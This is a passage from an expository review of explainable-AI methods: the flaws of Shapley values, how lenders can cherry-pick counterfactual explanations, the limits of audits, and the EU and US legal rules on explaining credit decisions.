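If all 16 combinations of features are equally likely, the absence of a bankruptcy nevertheless has a Shapley value of 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each missing account. The irrelevant feature has the largest absolute value because the bank approves three of the 16 combinations, none of which includes a bankruptcy. Learning that the applicant has never been bankrupt therefore doubles the average approval rate, from 3/16 to 3/8.

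To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. For at least one input, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 61.7 per cent of the functions and ranked first in 1.9 per cent. But each function has 16 inputs, and an irrelevant feature ranked first for only 1,664 of the more than one million inputs across all the functions. These functions are also not trained models. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues, including Marques-Silva, had reported a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and SHAP's results in their experiments.

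Huang and Marques-Silva consider the objection that the two measures answer different questions. They respond that irrelevant features should have no importance, partly because the smallest sets of changes never include them. This response is persuasive if the user wants to know what to change, but weaker if the user wants to know what the model takes into account. In the counterexample, a bankruptcy is important to the model's decisions because it rules out approval for everyone who has one.

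Researchers who work with Shapley values also stress that the scores depend on how one averages over the features not yet fixed. *Null importance* (2026) makes this point about zero scores in particular. The interventional version draws the remaining features without regard to the fixed ones, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that it gives a score of zero to any feature that never changes the model's output. The observational version, which accounts for correlations between features, may not. If people with high incomes tended to apply on Fridays, it could give the weekday a non-zero score even though the lender's formula doesn't use it.

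*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) defends the observational version, arguing that ignoring correlations can produce impossible combinations of values. It adds that the guaranteed zero matters less in practice because most trained models use every available feature to some degree. Even if that is true, it does not help someone who needs to know whether a model uses race.

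The critics' other finding, which is harder to answer, is that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of exactly zero. In an example from Marques-Silva, the value of the first of three features guarantees an output of 1/2 whatever the other two are, and changing that feature alone can change the output. Its Shapley value is zero because fixing it lowers the average output in some orders and raises it in others, and these contributions happen to cancel out. The other two features, both formally irrelevant to this output, have Shapley values of −0.06 and −0.25. A Shapley value of zero therefore proves none of the four claims in the table at the start of this section.

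*MinShap* (2026) describes a related problem in choosing features for a model. Suppose one variable influences a second, which influences a third, which influences the outcome. Once the third is known, the first two add no information, but they still have positive Shapley values because they are informative when the third is missing.

The critics now want to correct Shapley values rather than abandon them. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) propose new definitions, and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, calls the successor nuSHAP. One way to correct them is to stop averaging outputs and give a set of features a value of 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In the bank example, each account would then score 1/3 and bankruptcy would score 0.

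In the loan case, the same correction would give 1/3 each to income, years and debt, and zero to region and the weekday. Ordinary interventional SHAP, applied to the lender's score, gave region −0.75 and the weekday zero. The corrected version is better for an applicant who wants to know which features could reverse the refusal without a change in region. The ordinary version is better for an applicant who suspects the lender of using region, because an exactly calculated non-zero interventional value proves that the feature affects the score.

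## Who chooses which counterfactual is shown

Imagine a second loan applicant, identical to the first except for an income of 50, which gives a score of 19. Any of four single changes would get the loan approved: an income of 56, four and a half years in the job, a debt of 22.5, or an address in region 1. The lender would rather not discuss region, so it mentions only the income of 56 in its letter. The letter is true, and anyone with access to the model could confirm it. But the applicant will probably think the refusal was only about income, and won't learn that someone with the same finances in region 1 would have got the loan.

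The lender can do this because a prediction has many valid counterfactuals and the applicant sees only the ones the lender sends. Whether it has a motive depends on the situation. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A doctor and a patient usually want the same thing from an explanation, but a bank and a refused client often don't, and the bank may well choose the explanation that suits it.

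### How much choice a provider has

Brughmans and colleagues measured this freedom on 40 datasets. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each, drew 200 test cases per dataset, and explained every prediction with twelve methods, which produced 192,000 explanations. Ten of the methods were counterfactual algorithms with public code. The other two were SHAP and Anchors. Anchors looks for a rule that nearly always leads to the same output, such as "refuse if monthly income is below $5,000 and age is above 35".

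They used two measures. F is the set of all features, and E₁ to Eₙ are the sets of features that appear in the n explanations of one case. For a counterfactual explanation, the set consists of the features it changes.

relative feature exclusion = |(F \ E₁) ∪ … ∪ (F \ Eₙ)| ÷ |F|

relative feature span = |E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ| ÷ |F|

Exclusion is the share of features that at least one explanation leaves out, and span is the share that at least one explanation includes. For the applicant with an income of 50, the four routes have an exclusion of 100 per cent, because no feature changes in all of them, and a span of 80 per cent, because every feature except the weekday changes in at least one.

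The table shows the averages over all datasets, in per cent.

| Methods the provider can choose from | Exclusion, random forest | Exclusion, neural network | Span, random forest | Span, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four algorithms that aim only for small changes | 97.0 | 97.8 | 37.4 | 35.6 |
| Six algorithms that also aim for plausibility | 98.6 | 98.4 | 57.5 | 59.2 |
| All ten counterfactual algorithms | 99.6 | 99.6 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
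| All ten, plus SHAP and Anchors | 99.9 | 99.8 | 73.9 | 72.8 |

With all ten algorithms, a provider could exclude almost any feature from the explanation and include nearly two thirds of them. The span varied from about 20 per cent on a chess dataset to 100 per cent on several others, and the type of model made little difference. On the German credit data, the provider could exclude any feature for every person tested and include about 60 per cent.

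The exclusion figure is high partly because of how the measure works. A feature counts as avoidable unless all ten algorithms change it, and the sparsest algorithm alone left about 85 per cent of features unchanged. The measure also includes features that the model ignores. Still, the figure is so close to 100 per cent that most of the features that the models do use must also be avoidable. With 20 features, an exclusion figure of 99.6 per cent means an average of 0.08 unavoidable features per person, so at most about one person in twelve has any.

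The span is harder to interpret, because it counts every changed feature whether or not the change was necessary. Brughmans and colleagues give an example from the 1994 census data, a 26-year-old widowed Native American woman who the model predicted would earn less than $50,000. Nine of the ten algorithms found a counterfactual. Four of these changed her race and two changed her sex, but two others changed only her capital gains, from zero to $8,614. One of the four that changed her race also raised her capital gains to $8,614 and made four other changes. Since the capital gains were enough on their own, the change of race was unnecessary, and that counterfactual is no evidence that the model uses race. The span therefore shows how many features a provider could mention, not how many matter. A provider could blame a refusal on a harmless feature that played no part in it.

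In other respects the study understates the provider's freedom, because it varied only the algorithm. Brughmans and colleagues cite Goethals and others, who identified six stages at which a provider can influence an explanation. Besides choosing an algorithm, the provider can adjust its settings, run it again with different random choices, or change the training data, the model or the test data.

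### When selection becomes cherry-picking

A provider has to select some explanation, so selection alone can't count as cherry-picking. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition based on three things: the models the provider considers, the explanation methods it considers, and a criterion for ranking the results. Each combination of a model and a method produces one explanation for a given person. A method that makes random choices counts as a separate method for each seed. The criterion ranks these explanations, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't ranked first.

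In one example, Bob uses a model to make loan decisions based on income, gender and years worked. Alice is refused a loan and asks for an explanation. Bob tells her that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan, so she has no reason to complain. But Bob also had a counterfactual in which the only change was that Alice identified as male. He had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by that standard he should have given her this one.

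The definition depends entirely on the criterion. Suppose the lender in the loan case has always used the MAD-weighted distance. For the applicant with an income of 50, the income route has a length of 0.6, the years route 0.75 and the debt route about 0.94. For region, Russell's rescaled standard deviation (about 1.48 times the ordinary one) replaces the MAD, which gives a length of 1.56 if a quarter of past applicants live in region 1. The income route is the shortest, so the lender's letter isn't cherry-picked, though it is just as misleading as before. Hinns and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether a criterion is fair, so a provider who follows a criterion isn't cherry-picking under their definition, even if that criterion happens to hide what the provider would want hidden.

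A provider can also choose the criterion after seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues illustrate this with a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model refuses her, and the provider has five counterfactuals to choose from.

| Counterfactual | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income 28,000, male | **2** | 1.044 |
| Income 26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | **1.025** |
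| Income 35,000, male, age 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| Income 30,000, permanent job, age 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| Income 30,000, male, permanent job, age 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the provider's real criterion is the number of changes, it should report the first counterfactual, which reveals that gender matters. Instead, it can calculate the distances, find that the second counterfactual is nearest by 0.02, and claim that it always reports the nearest one, which would be a respectable criterion. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance because the provider omits the criterion it actually used.

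The provider's choice of scaling can also change which counterfactual is nearest. The distances above divide each change in income by 10,000, the range among these candidates. If the provider divided by 100,000 instead and kept the same scaling for age, the first counterfactual would be nearest again, at a distance of 1.000 compared with 1.020.

### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues consider auditors with three levels of access to the procedure.

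An auditor with full access receives the code, the model, the random seeds and the stated criterion, and can rerun everything. In one test on the census data, the provider ran DiCE's random-search version with ten seeds and claimed to report the nearest result, but it avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor could catch this because some reported counterfactuals were farther away than others in the same set.

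The outcome changed when the provider claimed to minimise the number of changes instead. Many counterfactuals tie for the fewest changes, so the provider could often avoid the three features without breaking its own rule. The auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but detected the provider's avoidance in eight of the first 100. If such cases turn up at random, an auditor who checked ten would miss them all 43 per cent of the time, and would need to check 36 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

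A clean audit shows only that the stated procedure produces the reported explanations. The provider may still have tried fifty seeds or several algorithms and stated only the combination it liked.

An auditor with partial access may have the code but not the seeds, for example, and then can't tell whether an odd result comes from deliberate selection or from chance. To see how much chance matters, Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE's random search on a random forest with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search. They ran each seed twice, once with all features free to change and once with the sensitive ones locked, and averaged the number of changed features over the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 resulting pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one.

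A restricted search can return a sparser counterfactual even though it has fewer to choose from. This version of DiCE stops at the first valid counterfactual it finds, and locking a feature can prevent pointless changes. In the other 75 pairs, the restricted run was no sparser than its partner, so an auditor who could compare the two runs in a pair would often guess correctly which was which. In practice the auditor sees only one run, and its average sparsity could have come from either setting. Closeness and plausibility varied with the seed in a similar way, and switching between versions of DiCE made more difference than changing the seed.

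These tests used only general measures of quality. An auditor could also look at which features change. Suppose an unrestricted search would change sex in 5 per cent of explanations. The chance that it would never change sex in 500 independent cases is less than one in a billion, so an auditor who can rerun the method would easily notice if the provider had locked that feature. The provider might reply that it locked sex to avoid useless advice, which is a common and often sensible practice. The auditor would mainly want to know whether the provider had declared the lock.

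At the lowest level of access, people see only the explanations, as when refused applicants or journalists pool their letters. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable at this level if the provider could have used any model, any method or any criterion, because some combination of the three would justify any given explanation. Finding one better counterfactual is enough to show that a provider cherry-picked, but showing that it did not requires ruling out every alternative.

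Letters can still contradict something the provider has said about its model. Hinns and colleagues describe a rule that approves applicants of one gender only if their income is above 50,000, and applicants of the other only if it is 50,000 or less. Under this rule, one refused applicant would learn that a higher income would have been enough for approval, and another that a lower income would have been enough. If the lender had claimed to use a linear model, these two letters would prove the claim false, because raising income in a linear model always moves the score in the same direction.

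### Would a fixed procedure or a full list be enough?

Hinns and colleagues conclude that limiting the provider's choices beforehand is better than looking for cherry-picking afterwards. They want developers to let users control every random seed, and providers to disclose their settings, seeds and computing budgets. Providers should state these budgets as a number of steps, because the same time limit allows a longer search on a faster computer. If a method is random, a policy should determine the seeds. They also want regulators to set standards for the criterion, methods and types of model in each field, such as banking.

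A procedure fixed and published in advance would stop a provider from choosing counterfactuals case by case or changing its criterion later, but the provider could still choose a procedure that suits it. The lender in the loan case could publish its formula for distance, leave region unlocked and follow the procedure faithfully. As long as nothing limited the income in a counterfactual, no counterfactual would change region, because income always supplies more points per unit of distance. Race changes were also missing from the law students' counterfactuals, which came from an honest search with a published distance. A procedure set by a regulator would at least not be designed to protect one provider's model, though it could miss the same features.

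The other obvious remedy, which Brughmans and colleagues consider, is to give people all the counterfactuals and let them choose. This would take the choice away from the provider, but they worry that it would give people too much information and expose the model to competitors. With numerical features, there are also infinitely many counterfactuals, so the provider would have to show something like the complete list of contrastive explanations instead. That list is finite, but with 23 features it could have up to 1,352,078 entries. Most real lists would be far shorter.

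For the applicant with an income of 50, the complete list would reveal that the model uses region, because changing region alone would change the decision. For the original applicant, with an income of 40, the complete list is income, years and debt, so region is missing even though the lender has hidden nothing. A complete list therefore prevents the lender from selectively omitting counterfactuals for one decision, but it doesn't show every recipient which features the model uses.

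Brughmans and colleagues also discuss combining many counterfactuals into one explanation, but note that the methods for combining them may disagree too. They settle on documentation, with the provider showing the recipient one or a few counterfactuals and explaining to a third party how it chose the data, model, algorithm and settings. The third party would judge whether the provider had taken the recipient's interests into account. This seems the most workable of their proposals, but Hinns and colleagues' results suggest that the third party should also be able to run the model on inputs of its own choosing, because the provider's documents might leave out the alternatives it rejected. The third party could then test whether the lender uses region by changing region for a large number of applicants, including some close to the threshold, without relying on the lender's counterfactuals.

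### Why a provider might show less

A provider may have honest reasons for not showing many counterfactuals. One is that they can reveal the model. In the loan case, the original applicant's three routes give away nearly the whole formula. If the applicant guesses that the formula is linear and counts the gap that each route closes as 1, each thousand of income is worth 1/16 (because 16 more is enough), each year 1/4 and each thousand of debt −1/20. The applicant's present total is 40/16 + 3/4 − 30/20 = 1.75, so the threshold must be 2.75. Anyone in region 0 can now predict the lender's decision by checking whether

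income ÷ 16 + years ÷ 4 − debt ÷ 20 ≥ 2.75

Multiplying both sides by 8 gives the lender's own weights and its threshold of 22. One more letter, from someone in region 1, would be enough to work out the weight of region.

Showing each person only one counterfactual would slow this down but not prevent it. Three refused applicants from region 0 who compared their letters would also have three points on the decision boundary, which is normally enough to determine it. The lender could protect itself better by rounding, for instance promising approval at an income of 60 instead of 56. The promise would still be true, but an applicant who relied on it would earn 4,000 more than necessary. The danger is smaller for a neural network, because a few points reveal only a small part of a curved boundary.

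The other reason is gaming, which means changing what the model measures without changing what it is meant to predict. Someone who learns that a debt of 10 is enough could borrow 20 from a relative, use it to pay down the bank debt and apply again. The lender's records would show less debt, but the person would be no more likely to repay. Showing more routes raises the chance that one of them can be gamed.

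Both concerns are legitimate, but they don't justify every omission. Applicants can't change their age or race to suit a lender, and providers often have the most reason to hide the use of those features. Telling people whether a model uses such a feature also reveals much less about the model than giving them a set of points on its boundary. And a provider can withhold details from applicants while still disclosing them to an auditor.

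### What EU law requires

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask whether an automated decision-making process exists and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the process. This right covers at least decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

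In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this provision in the case of the refused mobile phone contract. The credit assessment company had given the customer a misleading explanation. It told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit. But the phone operator had refused her because an assessment by the same company found that she could not afford €10 a month.

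The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, so that they can express their view and contest the decision. Neither the algorithm alone nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right.

Under the judgment, a national court may accept, for example, an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, but the judgment doesn't require one. It also doesn't specify how many counterfactuals a company must give or who selects them.

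Another paragraph matters more for unchanged features because it requires the explanation to enable people to understand which of their personal data the automated decision used. An applicant whose letter mentions only an income of 56 can't tell whether the decision used years, debt or region. Together, the two paragraphs suggest that a single counterfactual would often be insufficient unless the company also listed the data it used. The list wouldn't have to show how much each item counted, and it might include the weekday, which the lender's formula multiplies by zero. But it would stop the applicant from concluding that the decision didn't use region. The Court didn't discuss how the two paragraphs combine, so a national court might read them differently.

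The Court also limited companies' ability to withhold information by claiming it is a trade secret. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court found that EU law doesn't allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The procedure partly addresses the lender's concern about revealing its formula, since an authority can examine the formula without publishing it.

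These rules still apply, but the GDPR may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A draft described in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) would have amended fourteen articles of the GDPR. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that the member states had agreed on their position. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), negotiations will begin once the Parliament has a position too, which should happen in February 2027. The Commission also wanted to restructure Article 22, which restricts automated decisions and contains the right to contest them. An early Council draft seems to have dropped this change, as the digital rights network EDRi noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

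### "Principal reasons" in US credit law

American credit law relies on lists of reasons, like the ranked lists in the career-counselling experiments. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary as of 2025, listing more than four reasons was unlikely to help an applicant, and a lender didn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against them. It could give "length of residence" as a reason without elaborating, but it could not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

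Under the commentary, a lender using a scoring system can find the reasons in more than one way. It can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants, and list the factors with the largest shortfalls. The table applies both methods to the original applicant in the loan case, using invented averages.

| | Income | Years in job | Debt | Region |
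|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 6 | −12 | 0 |
| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 8 | −11.75 | 0.75 |
| Shortfall | **5** | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Average of all applicants | 21 | 7.5 | −8 | 0.75 |
| Shortfall | 1 | 1.5 | **4** | 0.75 |

The first comparison ranks income first and debt last, while the second ranks debt first. A lender that gives two reasons could therefore write "income and years in job" or "debt and years in job", and both would follow the commentary. Lists of reasons also leave the provider some choice, but less than counterfactuals do, because the method has to produce results similar to those of one of these two comparisons.

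Although none of the applicant's three routes changes region, its shortfall of 0.75 in both comparisons would put it in a list of four reasons but not in a list of two. Region would never be a reason for an applicant in region 1, who already has the maximum points for it.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan compared the two kinds of explanation in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They call both "feature-highlighting explanations" because each presents a few features as the relevant ones and withholds the rest. Both appeal to lenders because they work with complex models, don't require disclosure of the model, and seem to make compliance with the law automatic. Both also rest on assumptions that are easy to overlook, including that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, that data about other people are enough to put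 different features on one scale, and that the model will stay the same.

Barocas and colleagues argue that trying to fix these problems creates new ones. Deciding which features to highlight gives the lender a power that nobody checks. To choose well, the lender would need to know a lot about the applicant's life, so an explanation meant to respect the applicant's autonomy may require the lender to ask intrusive questions or make decisions on the applicant's behalf. They also see a tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden, as in the loan case, where three useful routes revealed the formula.

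A list of reasons doesn't show the applicant how much would have to change, or whether fixing everything on the list would be enough. A counterfactual shows both for one set of changes. The list is slightly more informative about unmentioned features. If the lender followed the rule, a feature missing from the list had a smaller shortfall, under the lender's method, than the ones on it. It may still have affected the score, and it may even have helped. A feature missing from a counterfactual may have had any effect, including a larger one than the feature that changed. In the loan case, debt has the largest shortfall in the second comparison, but the nearest counterfactual omits it.
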